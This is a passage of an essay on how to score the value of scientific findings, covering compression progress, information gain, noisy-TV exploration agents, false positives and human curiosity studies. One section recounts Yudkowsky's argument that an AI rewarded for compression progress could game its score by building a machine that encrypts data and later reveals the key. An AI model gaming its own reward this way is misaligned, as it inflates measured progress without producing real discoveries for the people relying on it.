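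David Lewis gave an extreme version of the problem in 1983. He held that the laws of nature are the regularities in the true system of statements that best balances simplicity and strength. But for any system S, however complicated, we can define a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where S is true and to nothing in other worlds. If F is a basic word of the language, the whole theory can be stated as "everything is F", which is as short as a theory can be and rules out every world in which S is false.

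Part of this trick fails against compression progress. An observer that does not already have F must define it, which takes as many bits as stating S. If the observer's language already contains F in a form it can use to reconstruct the data, the observer already has the theory and makes no progress. The problem remains when comparing observers and when choosing an observer's first language.

### Similarity and natural properties

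Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other, if every possible property counts equally. He called this the ugly duckling theorem. With two swans, A and B, and a duckling, C, there are eight possible properties, one for each set of objects that could have it. A and B share two of them, "being A or B" and "being A, B or C". A and C also share two, "being A or C" and "being A, B or C". With N distinct objects, any two share exactly 2ᴺ⁻² properties.

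The infinite case is no better. Treanor, in *Truth and Epistemic Value*, quotes an argument by David Vander Laan about possible worlds. Suppose that P is true in one world and false in another. For every statement Q that is true in both, the worlds disagree about "if Q, then P". They therefore disagree about at least as many statements as are true in both, even if we would call the difference tiny.

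This is a problem for Treanor's measure of knowledge, and for any other measure that rewards finding patterns. Finding a pattern means noticing that different cases are alike in some respect, so such a measure has to give some respects more weight than others. Watanabe concluded that these weights come from outside logic. They could come from what people care about, in which case the measure depends on purposes again.

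Lewis thought they could come from the world. He held that a few properties, such as mass and charge, are natural, so things that share them are really alike. The rest are arbitrary groupings like "being A or C". He required scientists to write their theories in a language whose basic words refer only to natural properties. This requirement excludes F and gives swans their ordinary similarity. Treanor relies on the same distinction. An apple shares infinitely many properties with Mount Everest, but Mount Everest is not even roughly a copy of an apple.

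If natural properties exist, they would give a purpose-free definition the language it needs. But people have to discover which properties are natural, and their best evidence that a property is natural is that having a word for it makes successful theories shorter. So scientists would have to know much of the right theory before they could use it to measure progress. Lewis thought we can deny that all properties are equal without having an alternative ready. That is fair as philosophy, but calculating a score requires an alternative.

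### Variables and records

The choice of variables affects the score even when nobody uses strange predicates. A hospital that records whether each patient recovered collects at most 1 bit per patient. If it also records which of 1,024 equally popular shampoos each patient uses, it collects another 10 bits, at least ten times as much information about shampoo as about recovery. It could reverse the proportion by recording recovery on a fine scale and shampoo only as cheap or expensive. Both sets of records would be accurate, but the first would make sense for a shampoo company and the second for a doctor.

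The records matter as well, because compression progress grows with the amount of data that a regularity covers. Suppose an observer stores a billion purchases and the records of 1,000 patients with a rare disease. A pattern that saves 0.1 bits per purchase scores 100 million bits. A discovery that saves 10 bits per patient scores 10,000. Shops kept the first set of records to sell more goods, and this purpose now makes a small regularity in shopping look 10,000 times as good as a medical discovery. (Giving more weight to important data could correct this, but someone would have to decide what is important.)

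A change of language, variables or records can change which of two results scores higher. Conventions such as the metre do not have this effect, since changing from metres to feet never changes which of two tables is longer. The need for a unit therefore doesn't make length subjective, but the choices behind these measures matter more. Once the observer is fixed, the measures do not depend on its goals. However, the person who sets up the observer can build in a purpose, deliberately or not, and no one can tell this from the final score.

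### Laws that serve many users

A broad law may be worth pursuing even if nobody knows who will use it. An American Scientist review of Kitcher's work describes Richard Feynman's view that a problem is important if its solution sheds unexpected light on other problems. This test doesn't refer to a user, and it would rank a theory of atoms far above a count of sand grains.

Ordinary information gain doesn't measure this kind of breadth, because it depends only on how probable the law seemed beforehand. We could instead calculate the gain on each question and add them up. A law that settles a thousand yes-or-no questions, each at even odds, would then score 1,000 bits, while a fact that settles one such question would score 1 bit.

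This depends on who writes the list of questions. The parity of a heap also settles whether it divides into two equal piles, whether adding a grain would make the number odd, and any number of similar questions we could invent. Counting the practical abilities a result gives people has the same problem. Treanor points out that nobody can say where one ability ends and the next begins without already having a way to count truths. We could count only questions that people actually ask, but that is Kitcher's position again.

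One reason not to restrict the list too much, according to Grimm, is that people's practical concerns are varied and hard to predict. Whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child matters to his biographer, and an entry in the Wichita telephone directory matters to the person who checks it. Grimm compares true belief to clean water, which we should not pollute even if we have enough of our own, because others may need it. On this view every truth has a possible use, but a law that applies to many situations is more likely to meet somebody's need than the position of a grain of sand.

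Breadth is a reasonable guide to value when future users are unknown. Judging by breadth would still undervalue the pipe inspection, which answers one narrow question for one person and is worth 98 to them.

The case for broad laws is strongest when one result includes another. An astronomer can use Newton's law and the present positions and speeds of the planets to calculate a table of their future positions. Given time for the calculation, anyone with the law and the starting data can therefore do at least as well as someone with only the table, whatever their goals. This is a case of Blackwell's ordering, which doesn't require a list of questions the results should answer. But nobody can derive a test for faulty pipes from a law of the tides, or the reverse, so ranking those two requires an assumption about who will use them.

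## Noise and patterns made to order

A map of sand grains scores highly because the world contains more detail than anyone needs. An observer can also score bits without learning anything about the world if someone manufactures data that are easy to compress once the observer knows a secret.

### A seed behind eight million bits

Steve Rayhawk suggested a counterexample to compression progress in 2009, and *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) sets it out in detail. It uses a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that expands a short secret seed into a long string that looks random. An observer with limited computing time records the string before reading the seed. Without the seed, it cannot compress the string and has to store every digit. Once it has the seed, it can store just the seed and the generator. In Looks's version, a seed of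 n bits produces 2ⁿ digits, so anyone who wants more progress can increase n. Looks adds that such progress "would be very uninteresting to most people".

Suppose the seed has 256 bits, a common length for cryptographic keys, and the string has 8 million digits, or one megabyte. The description shrinks from 8 million bits to 256, plus a few thousand for the generator if the observer doesn't already have it. Learning the bias in the record of 1,000 answers saved 526 bits, so reading one seed counts for about as much as 15,000 discoveries of that size, even though the observer has learned only one arbitrary number.

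Copying a sentence a million times also produces an artificial regularity, but an observer soon expects the repetition and makes no further progress. With seeds, progress never ends, because each new one produces another string that the observer cannot compress, followed by another saving of nearly 8 million bits. After a few rounds the observer knows exactly what the source is doing, and a person would be bored, but the formula still counts each saving in full.

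The observer's total description gets longer in every round, because the new string adds 8 million bits and the seed then removes all but 256 of them. Compression progress compares two compressors on the same history, so it includes the bits removed by the seed but not those added by the string. Subtracting the added bits would defeat the trick, but it would also penalise almost every observation, so an observer would do best to stay in a dark room.

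The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar objection with Schmidhuber at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to Yudkowsky's 2016 talk at Stanford University, transcribed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *AI Alignment*, Schmidhuber had proposed better compression of environmental data as the one goal an advanced AI needs, since both science and art serve it. Yudkowsky replied that the way to maximise it would be to build a machine that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. If the original stream is all ones, the observer's description shrinks from the full length of the encrypted stream to little more than the key.

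The observer in Rayhawk's example just comes across a string and its seed, but an AI with Schmidhuber's goal would have a reason to build the machine. The machine would have to choose each key itself and hide it for a while, because an observer that already knew the key would have no long description to shorten. Yudkowsky used the case to make the broader point that people check a proposed goal against examples they like, while the AI searches a much larger set of possibilities, where the highest score may belong to something nobody considered.

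Later versions of the definition still allow the trick. Herrmann and Schmidhuber favour objects that share structure with the observer's history, and a revealed key qualifies because it shortens the description of something the observer has already stored. Scoring expected progress instead of past progress doesn't exclude the trick either, because an observer that has watched the machine reveal a hundred keys can reasonably expect another 8 million bits of progress from the next one.

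A system that Schmidhuber built in 1997 has a partial defence against patterns made to order. Two learning modules proposed experiments to each other and bet on the results, and the loser's stake went to the winner. Either module could decline a bet. A module that hid a seed might win a few times, but an opponent that kept losing should learn to refuse bets of that kind, provided it can recognise them.

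### When the trick fails

Looks shows that the size of the reward depends on how an observer charges for computing time and on which programs it can find.

Schmidhuber's basic measure counts only the length of a program, so an observer with unlimited time does not need to read the seed. It can store the first 256 or so digits of the string and a short program that tries every possible seed until the generator's output matches those digits, then prints the rest. Together these are about as long as a program that contains the seed, so reading the seed saves almost nothing. The observer might still make progress once, when it first works out how the generator operates, but that is a real regularity, and further seeds would add nothing.

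But nobody could run this program, because a computer that checked a billion billion seeds per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try all 2²⁵⁶ of them.

The other version of Schmidhuber's measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. Checking one seed takes roughly 2⁸ steps, so the full search takes 2²⁶⁴ steps and adds 264 bits. Once the seed is known, printing 8 million digits takes about 2²³ steps and adds 23 bits. Reading the seed therefore lowers the measure by about 240 bits for an observer that could otherwise use the search program.

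Looks gets a much smaller figure, log n, because the string in his example is so long. Printing its 2ⁿ digits already takes about 2ⁿ steps, and searching for the seed takes only about n times as long. For a 20-bit seed and a string of a million digits, the seed saves about 4 bits.

Counting the logarithm of the time also limits how much an observer can gain from many seeds at once. Finding a thousand hidden seeds takes a thousand times as long as finding one, which adds only 10 bits to the total, and printing a thousand strings adds the same 10 bits. Revealing all thousand seeds together therefore still yields only about 240 bits. But if the machine reveals each seed before it produces the next string, each seed yields about 240 bits.

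The table leaves out the length of the generator, which is the same before and after.

| Observer | What it counts | Before the seed | After the seed | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited time | Length | About 256 bits | 256 bits | Almost none |
| Unlimited time | Length and log of time | About 520 bits | About 279 bits | About 240 bits |
| Limited time | Length | 8 million bits | 256 bits | Almost 8 million bits |
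| Limited time | Length and log of time | 8 million bits | About 279 bits | Almost 8 million bits |

Only the last two rows describe observers that could exist. Looks points out that compression progress is intended for these observers, which lack the computing time to search for seeds. Penalizing computing time does not protect them, because they have no shorter description until they read the seed.

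Information gain gives a much smaller reward. If all seeds are equally likely, learning the right one gains 256 bits, however long the string is. (A perfect Bayesian observer would gain nothing from being told the seed, because it would already have worked it out from the string.) But 256 bits is still 256 times the gain from learning whether a drug works when the odds are even.

### Giving important data more weight

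Looks's remedy is to multiply the bits saved on each kind of data by a weight that reflects how important the data are:

weighted progress = Σ weight × (old description length − new description length).

Pseudorandom strings would have a weight of zero, while books and pictures of human faces would have positive weights. Looks calls the result "somewhat less elegant, but perhaps more practical". He argues that people already weight data this way, most obviously in their interest in faces and in relations between people. He thinks even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they come from bodily experience.

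Weighted compression progress is not purpose-free. Two observers with the same history and compressor can score the same result differently because they care about different data. When one law covers several kinds of data, someone also has to decide which weight applies to the bits that state the law.

It's also hard to choose weights that block the trick. A machine could encrypt books instead of rows of ones, and revealing the key would then shorten the description of data that have a high weight. If we assigned weights according to how the data look before anyone decodes them, encrypted books would count as noise, but the codebreakers who read German military messages in the Second World War would have received no credit. Recovering a key may save the same number of bits whether the result is trivial or affects the course of a war.

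Another defence is to measure progress only on a fixed collection of data, so that the agent cannot raise its score by manufacturing new strings. This is a good safeguard against an agent that might exploit its own score, but whoever selects the collection decides what the agent can get credit for. For example, a collection assembled before Galileo built his telescope would have contained almost nothing that his discovery of four moons of Jupiter could help compress.

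We also can't exclude data just because an observer produced it, since scientists produce data too. Schmidhuber notes that many physicists invent experiments to create data governed by laws that nobody yet knows. A more promising test is whether the regularity also shortens records from other sources. A law of particle physics shortens records of stars as well as records from accelerators, whereas an encryption key shortens only one string. This test would exclude one-off secrets without referring to anyone's goals, but it would also exclude a true explanation of a single event, such as the cause of one plane crash.

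### Static on a screen

Real noise has no hidden key that would make it predictable. In theory, surprisal fails as a measure of interest here and information gain is preferable, but a working system has to distinguish noise from what it has not yet learned before spending much time on either. Researchers call uncertainty epistemic if more data can remove it and aleatoric if no amount of data can.

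Schmidhuber's 1991 system used a second network to make this distinction. The first network predicted what the agent would see, and the second predicted how much the first would change. Noise gave the first network widely varying targets, but over time these hardly changed it. The second network could therefore learn to predict no improvement from noise, and the agent was rewarded only for predicted improvement.

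*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares two idealised agents. The entropy-seeking agent prefers actions whose outcomes it finds hardest to predict, while the information-seeking agent prefers actions with the highest expected information gain. In the notation used earlier, the first maximises H(y) and the second H(y) − H(y | θ), where θ now stands for the environment. In a deterministic environment, an agent that knows θ can predict every outcome, so H(y | θ) is zero and both agents maximise the same quantity. In a random environment, the entropy-seeking agent pursues noise instead of working out which environment it is in.

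Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, introduced the information-seeking agent for random environments and proved that it does not treat noise as information. They also showed that it avoids actions that would trap it permanently. Its prior covers a universal class of environments, so it avoids the earlier problem of an observer whose hypotheses all misdescribe a fair coin. Exact calculation with such a prior is impossible, so practical agents must use approximations that may fail.

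Yuri Burda and colleagues made the noisy TV a well-known problem for learning agents in 2018, and researchers now test two forms of it. In one, the screen is always on somewhere in the environment, and in the other, the agent can turn it on as if by remote control. The second is harder because the agent can produce noise wherever it goes.

Burda's own method, random network distillation, rewards an agent according to one network's error in predicting the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed. The target output for a given picture never changes, so familiar pictures stop earning a reward. But a screen of static never shows the same picture twice, so its reward can persist. Augustine Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed a different correction in 2022. Their network predicts both the next observation and how noisy it will be, and the reward is the prediction error minus a multiple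 of the expected noise. This works once the network has learned how noisy each source is, but until then the agent may favour the noise.

### Rewarding improvement instead of error

A more recent method measures the improvement directly. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, call it learning progress monitoring, or LPM. One network predicts the next observation. A second network estimates how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

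expected log error before the update − log error now,

where the error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual observations. If an update does not help with static, the two terms are equal on average and the reward averages zero.

This is close to compression progress. If the errors follow a normal distribution, halving the average squared error saves half a bit for every number the model predicts. However, LPM does not subtract the bits needed to describe the model. Instead, it reduces the risk of rewarding memorisation by testing each version of the model on observations that arrived after its last update.

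Hou and colleagues prove that an idealised form of the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that under certain conditions it is zero exactly when the gain is zero. The second result is the one that matters for noise. The first sets only a lower limit on the reward, so a large reward does not guarantee a large gain. The proof assumes normally distributed errors and a simplified formula for the likelihood. It also shows why the method uses a second network. Comparing the current error with that of a single earlier model could give a negative reward even when the agent has learned something.

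In the simplest test of LPM, the agent saw pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to the same picture, and a picture of a 1 led to a random picture of a digit from 2 to 9. LPM's reward fell to zero for both after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker's method took about 400 steps and temporarily gave more reward for the random pictures. A third method, which rewards an agent for reaching states far from those it remembers, gave more reward for the random pictures throughout.

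They then put agents in a three-dimensional maze with three rooms and 2,176 places to visit, where their only reward came from their own learning. Without noise, agents using the method based on distance from remembered states visited the most places, 1,276 on average. LPM agents visited the most when one wall of the middle room displayed static (1,434) and when standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph (1,340).

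Each of these averages comes from ten runs, so chance may have affected them. LPM averaged about 1,348 places over the three conditions, which implies about 1,269 without noise, so it apparently explored more with static on the wall. Static should not help a method explore a maze, so that difference of 165 places may be due to chance. LPM's average lead over the next best method was only 95 places, so it may be due to chance too.

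The third test used a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. In the noisy version, the agent could also choose an action that froze the car and displayed random numbers. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent reached.

| What the method rewards | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in prediction (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
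| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Distance from remembered states | 82.2% | 53.5% |
| Failure to imitate a fixed random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on things the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The last method was supposed to ignore noise by considering only what the agent can affect. It probably failed here because the agent itself could switch the noise on. Disagreement among models worked better. Several models that have seen enough static all learn to predict its average, so they stop disagreeing about it even though every prediction is wrong.

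LPM's exploration fell the least when the researchers added noise, but three other methods in the table explored more than LPM without it. LPM's lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain, because there were only five runs and LPM's results varied by about 15 percentage points. The researchers also compared the methods on Atari games, each with and without noise. LPM did best in four of the six comparisons, with 128 runs each. In *Space Invaders*, the strongest method without noise scored nothing once idle actions produced random photographs, whereas LPM's score fell by 3.9%.

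These experiments are good evidence that rewarding an agent for improving its predictions can keep it away from noise, though the agent may do worse where there is no noise. They are weaker evidence about which findings are valuable, since the agents were visiting places in mazes and games. The noise also contained no hidden pattern. Such an agent would still be attracted to a television that displayed encrypted pictures and later revealed the key.

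### Coincidences in finite data

Even pure noise contains patterns if an observer looks for enough of them. Suppose a researcher tests 500 hypotheses, all false, and accepts any result that would occur by chance no more than 5% of the time. About 25 will pass. They will look like regularities in the original data but won't hold up in new data.

Description length limits this because a pattern has to save more bits than it takes to state. By the counting argument that showed how few strings have short programs, the chance that a code chosen in advance shortens a record of fair coin tosses by k bits or more is at most

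2⁻ᵏ.

The same limit holds for other kinds of noise if the observer compares the new code with the best code for that noise. For example, the probability of saving 4.3 bits is at most 5%.

If the observer may choose among 500 patterns, it has to state which one it is using, and that takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. Naming a pattern and then using it to encode the data amounts to one larger code, so the limit applies to the whole search. For a net saving of 4.3 bits, a pattern has to save about 13.3 bits before those 9 are subtracted. Each pattern has at most a one in 10,000 chance of doing that, so the chance that any of the 500 does is at most 5%. Statisticians reach the same threshold with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests.

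Suppose someone tosses 500 fair coins 1,000 times each and looks for a biased one. A coin that lands heads 532 times just counts as biased at the 5% significance level, but a code for 53.2% heads saves only about 3 bits, fewer than the 5 needed to state the bias. The most lopsided of the 500 coins will typically have about 549 heads or 549 tails. A code for that bias saves about 7 bits, but naming the coin and stating its bias takes 14, so it is still shorter to describe all the coins as fair. Using that code anyway would waste about 7 bits on average over the coin's next 1,000 tosses.

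The number of bits needed to name a pattern grows slowly with the size of the search. A program that considers a million patterns needs about 20 bits to name one, only 11 more than for 500. The names can also differ in length. A hypothesis that seemed likely from the start could have a one-bit name if the other 499 had names of ten bits each. But the observer has to assign the names before it looks at the data. If someone tries 500 patterns and then gives the most successful one a short name, the length of that name doesn't account for the search, and the limit no longer holds.

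This protection also makes the observer miss real but weak effects. A coin that lands heads 53% of the time saves only about 2.6 bits per 1,000 tosses, so it takes about 5,400 tosses to offset the 14 bits. By then the bias is well established, but a scientist who wants promising leads may prefer an earlier and less reliable signal.

The limit also depends on describing the noise correctly. Suppose the readings in a record drift slowly upwards, but an observer encodes each one separately. Any other series that drifts upwards, such as the height of a growing child, will then help to compress the record, and the saving can reach thousands of bits. If the observer had already learned about the drift, the child's height would not help to compress the record.

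### Surprising findings that are false

A search that ranks results by information gain has the same problem, because false findings are often surprising. This affects programs such as AutoDiscovery, which search datasets for results with high Bayesian surprise.

Suppose a program tests 500 hypotheses, of which five are true, and gives each a prior probability of 1%. Its test detects a true hypothesis 80% of the time and wrongly accepts a false one 5% of the time. About four true hypotheses and 25 false ones will pass. If the program treats every pass as proof, it gains 6.6 bits from each, or about 190 bits, of which about 165 come from false findings. Lower prior probabilities increase the share from false findings, since a less likely hypothesis yields more bits when it passes but is less likely to be true.

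The fault here lies in how the program updates its beliefs, not in the formula for information gain. Under Bayes' rule, passing one test raises the probability of a hypothesis from 1% to only 14%, a gain of 0.35 bits. Passing a second, independent test raises it to 72%, a further gain of 1.26 bits. The successful replication therefore scores more than three times as much as the original finding.

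This result depends on the program using the correct error rate for its test. If it assumes that the test accepts only 0.1% of false hypotheses, a single pass raises its confidence to 89% and gains about 5.4 bits of information. The replication then adds only about 0.2 bits, so a search that ranks results by information gain would move on to new hypotheses and leave most of its false findings unchecked.

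## What people attend to, choose to study and rate as interesting

To find out whether people value information gain or compression progress, psychologists have recorded where people look, which tasks they practise and which answers they will wait for. Other researchers have asked people to rate findings and compared the ratings with computed scores. The behaviour of learning agents is not evidence of what people value, because researchers design those agents to pursue these measures.

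### Where people look

Itti and Baldi recorded 10,192 rapid eye movements from eight people watching 50 video clips of crowded places, video games and television. Four of the eight watched each clip. For each part of the picture, the researchers computed Bayesian surprise, which is how much the latest images changed the probabilities in a simple model that tracked features such as colour, orientation and motion. About 72% of the eye movements ended at places with more surprise than average. The figure rose to 84% for places that all four viewers looked at.

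The researchers compared surprise with five other measures, including local entropy and salience, which is how much a place stands out from its surroundings. Surprise predicted gaze nearly 20% better than salience and 60% better than entropy. Salience differs from surprise in that a light blinking continually against a still background always stands out but is surprising only for a moment.

The best predictor of where a viewer looked was where the other three looked. People therefore share reasons for looking that the surprise measure does not capture. This is expected, because a model of colour and motion cannot represent a familiar face or the score in a football match.

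Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022), in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, found that monkeys attended most to moderately surprising events, without any reward for doing so. Human infants show a similar preference. Wu and colleagues attribute the preference to learners' limits, since a learner gains from an informative source only as long as it can process the content. The preference fits compression progress better than surprisal, because a very improbable event may teach a learner little if it is far beyond the learner's understanding.

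### Which tasks people practise

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, tested whether people avoid tasks that nobody can learn. They analysed data from 382 people who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, saw one of its members and guessed which of two foods it liked. The monster's appearance determined the answer in three of the families, and the answer was random in the fourth.

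Everyone first played 15 turns with each family and then had 250 turns to use as they liked. The researchers told 196 players to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test, and gave the other 186 no goal.

| What determined the monster's food | Share of turns, no goal | Share of turns, told to learn |
|---|---|---|
| One feature, the only one that varied | 33% | 21% |
| One of two varying features | 21% | 19% |
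| A combination of two features | 22% | 23% |
| Nothing (random) | 23% | 37% |

The players who were trying to learn spent more time on the random family, which was noise, than on anything else. They may have taken their poor results with it as a sign that they had more to learn.

Ten and colleagues then modelled each player's choices using the player's success rate over the last 15 turns with a family and their learning progress, which is the change in success rate between the earlier and later parts of those turns. Learning progress is roughly equivalent to compression progress. For over 70% of players, the model that used both quantities fitted better than models that used either one alone.

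This is good evidence that people respond to their own progress, but the effect was uneven. The weight on learning progress averaged less than 0.1 after normalisation, and it varied so much that many players must have had a negative weight. Of the players whose choices mainly followed learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly followed their success rate. The measure of learning progress is also noisy over so few turns. If someone guesses at random for 15 turns, their success rate will typically change by about 26 percentage points between two roughly equal halves by chance alone.

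The experiment also happens to test whether a measure is purpose-free, because it changed people's goals while holding their knowledge fixed. The two groups had done equally well in the opening turns, so they differed mainly in what the researchers had asked of them. The average weight on learning progress was almost the same in both groups. The weight on success rate was positive for players without a goal, who tended to choose easy families, and negative for those told to learn. So people's response to progress did not seem to depend on the goal, but much of their other behaviour did.

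Other experiments also found that people respond to learning progress. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let adults explore environments with learnable but noisy sequences of events. The adults were more likely to stay where they were learning faster. Both expected progress and how new a place looked influenced where they went next. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) reported similar results for 102 four-year-olds who guessed where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. Children whose choices were guided more by progress tended to learn better.

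*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* cites an earlier finding by Liquin and Lombrozo that people become curious partly because they think further exploration is likely to teach them something. This is close to Herrmann and Schmidhuber's definition of interest as expected compression progress.

### Curiosity about what people will need

Expected progress doesn't account for whether the knowledge will ever be needed. Dubey and Griffiths start with that consideration in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*. They ask which questions someone should study if some will come up again later and a correct answer will then earn a reward.

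Let pₖ be the probability that question k comes up and cₖ the person's confidence, meaning the probability that they will answer it correctly. The value of what they know is

V = Σ pₖ cₖ.

Confidence grows with the number of exposures h, quickly at first and then more slowly, as c = 1 − e^(−γh), where γ is larger for questions that are easier to learn. Dubey and Griffiths identify curiosity about a question with the rate at which V rises as the person studies it:

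curiosity = p γ e^(−γh) = p γ (1 − c).

If every question is equally likely to come up and equally easy to learn, people are most curious about questions they know nothing about. If a question's chance of coming up again is proportional to how often the person has met it, curiosity is highest at a confidence of about 63%. Dubey and Griffiths give the example of someone in San Francisco, who is normally more curious about the local weather than about the weather in Kakamega, a town in Kenya. If that person accepts a job in Kakamega, their curiosity should shift toward the weather there.

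To test this, the researchers showed people 40 trivia questions and asked how confident they were of each answer and how curious they were about it. Participants could then reveal any answer by waiting an extra ten seconds. Finally, they answered ten of the questions for an eight-cent bonus per correct answer. Before the waiting stage, the researchers told one group that the ten questions were more likely to be ones they had felt confident about, and told the other group that the ten would be chosen at random.

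The results for the 253 people in the analysis matched the model. When the bonus questions favoured confident answers, people most often revealed answers they were moderately confident about. When the bonus questions were chosen at random, they most often revealed answers they did not know. In a second experiment, people could practise three games, which involved finding sequences of one, three or six key presses. They practised the three-press game most when any of the games might earn the bonus, but switched to the six-press game, the hardest, when it had an 80% chance of being the one that counted towards the bonus.

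In both experiments, what people chose to learn depended on what they would later need. This fits the value of information better than any purpose-free measure, because a trivia answer gives a person the same information gain whether or not the question appears in a paid quiz. But the payment weakens this conclusion, since someone who waits ten seconds for an answer may be curious about it or may just want the eight cents. Before participants knew how the bonus worked, their curiosity ratings did peak at moderate confidence, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of about 0.2).

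People can attend to something or be curious about it without judging it important. This research routinely uses trivia questions because they easily make people curious, though few would say that the answers matter. These experiments can show that a measure describes what holds people's attention, but to find out whether it selects worthwhile results, researchers have to ask people about the results.

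### Statistical rules and medical experts

Data-mining researchers began asking experts what they found interesting long before language models could write hypotheses. Their programs search a database for rules of the form "if A, then B" and may produce far more than anyone can read, so researchers proposed many scores of interestingness that a program can calculate from the data alone. Carvalho, Freitas and Ebecken (2005) point out in *Evaluating the Correlation Between Objective Rule Interestingness Measures and Real Human Interest* that such a score only estimates how interesting a rule is to the user, which is inherently subjective.

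*Evaluation of Rule Interestingness Measures* (2004) tested dozens of these scores against a medical expert's judgments of rules that a program had found in hepatitis data. In *Comparison between Objective Interestingness Measures and Real Human Interest* (2004), which also used hepatitis data, two scores matched the expert's judgments best. One was recall, the share of cases of B in which A also holds. The other was a version of the chi-squared statistic, which measures how much the frequency of A and B occurring together differs from what chance would produce.

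Chi-squared is closely related to compression. When A and B are weakly linked, the ordinary statistic is about 1.4 times the number of bits saved by using A to encode B, before subtracting the bits needed to state the rule. A measure closely related to compression progress was therefore among the best predictors of a doctor's interest. Recall was also among them, though it has little to do with compression. If A holds for every patient, for example, the rule has perfect recall but gives no information about B.

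The evidence is thin because it comes from one expert and one disease. A Japanese study, *医学知識発見におけるルールの興味深さ指標の評価* ("Evaluating the interestingness of rules in medical knowledge discovery"), compared forty scores with an expert's verdicts on meningitis and then on hepatitis. It suggests that how well the scores work depends on how firm the doctor's hypotheses are, and that doctors could use several scores together to form and test hypotheses. If so, what the doctor already believes matters, and a score computed from the data alone leaves it out. Information gain includes those beliefs, but someone has to measure them.

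### AutoDiscovery

AutoDiscovery, a program from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, measures a language model's beliefs instead. In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) give it a dataset with a description but no research question. Copies of the model propose an experiment, predict its outcome, write and run the code, and check the result. All the experiments are analyses of existing data. The program uses Bayesian surprise to decide what to investigate next.

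To measure a belief, the program asks the model the same question 30 times: is this hypothesis true or false? The model's answers vary because it generates text partly at random. If k of the n answers are "true", the program represents the model's belief by a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a probability:

before the test: Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k).

The average belief is the first number divided by the sum of the two. The program then shows the model the test results and asks another n times. If k′ of these answers are "true", it adds them to the earlier ones:

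after the test: Beta(1 + k + k′, 1 + 2n − k − k′).

Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence from the first distribution to the second. In the original version, a finding counts as surprising only if the average belief also crosses from one side of 0.5 to the other, or reaches it. Three invented cases show how this works:

| "True" before the test | "True" after the test | Average belief | KL divergence | Surprising? |
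|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0.78 to 0.45 | 10.9 bits | Yes |
| 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 | 0.53 to 0.44 | 1.0 bits | Yes |
| 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0.97 to 0.52 | 25.9 bits | No |

The last case has by far the largest divergence, and the model almost completely reversed its answers. It still receives no reward, because the program weights the earlier and later answers equally and their average stays just above 0.5. The second case is only a mild shift in the model's answers to an open question, yet it receives the same reward as the first.

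The number of bits also depends on how many times the program queries the model. If it made 60 queries instead of 30 and got the same proportions, the divergence in the first case would rise from about 11 bits to 22, although the model would have learned nothing more about the world. If we treat the hypothesis as a yes-or-no question, the change from 0.78 to 0.45 is a gain of only 0.37 bits.

Agarwal and colleagues addressed some of these problems in February 2026. They replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one that grows with the change in belief. They also replaced the KL divergence with the change in the average, which they found sufficient and easier to interpret. They divided this change by the largest possible change, so that runs with different numbers of answers are comparable. Finally, they let the model answer with one of five degrees of belief or with no comment.

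The researchers kept the rule for combining earlier and later answers because the model combined them badly by itself. Its initial belief that health strongly predicts lifespan was 0.96. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, that belief fell to 0.51, about what it would be if the initial belief were ignored. The rule gives 0.74 instead. It also lets researchers choose how much weight new evidence gets, so they, rather than the observer, set how surprising a result can be.

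### Searching for surprise

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new hypothesis grows out of the experiments on the branch above it. The original program decides which branch to extend by calculating, for each hypothesis H,

(surprising findings at or below H) / N(H) + C √(2 log N(parent) / N(H)),

where N counts the visits to a part of the tree. The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, and the second favours branches that the program has rarely visited. C sets the balance between the two. The program also limits the number of branches that can grow from one point, and allows more as the visits add up. At the end, a language model helps to merge hypotheses that mean the same thing.

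Agarwal and colleagues ran the program on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. The number of surprising findings was 5% to 29% higher than with other search methods, and the program did best on 17 of the datasets. When they replaced the original model, GPT-4o, with the reasoning model o4-mini, a simpler search that always extended the best branch did equally well.

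These counts only show that the search is good at finding what it was designed to find. Agarwal and colleagues also had two people check 175 experiments from one dataset, and the checkers judged about 98% of them valid and faithfully carried out. That is reassuring about the code, but a well-run experiment can still produce a false finding, and a search for surprise tends to collect false findings.

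### What raters thought of the findings

To test whether the model's surprise matched people's, Agarwal and colleagues ran the search with four rewards. One was Bayesian surprise. For the other three, they asked the model whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, and used the share of "yes" answers as the reward. They pooled 1,620 hypotheses from four datasets, and three people rated each one.

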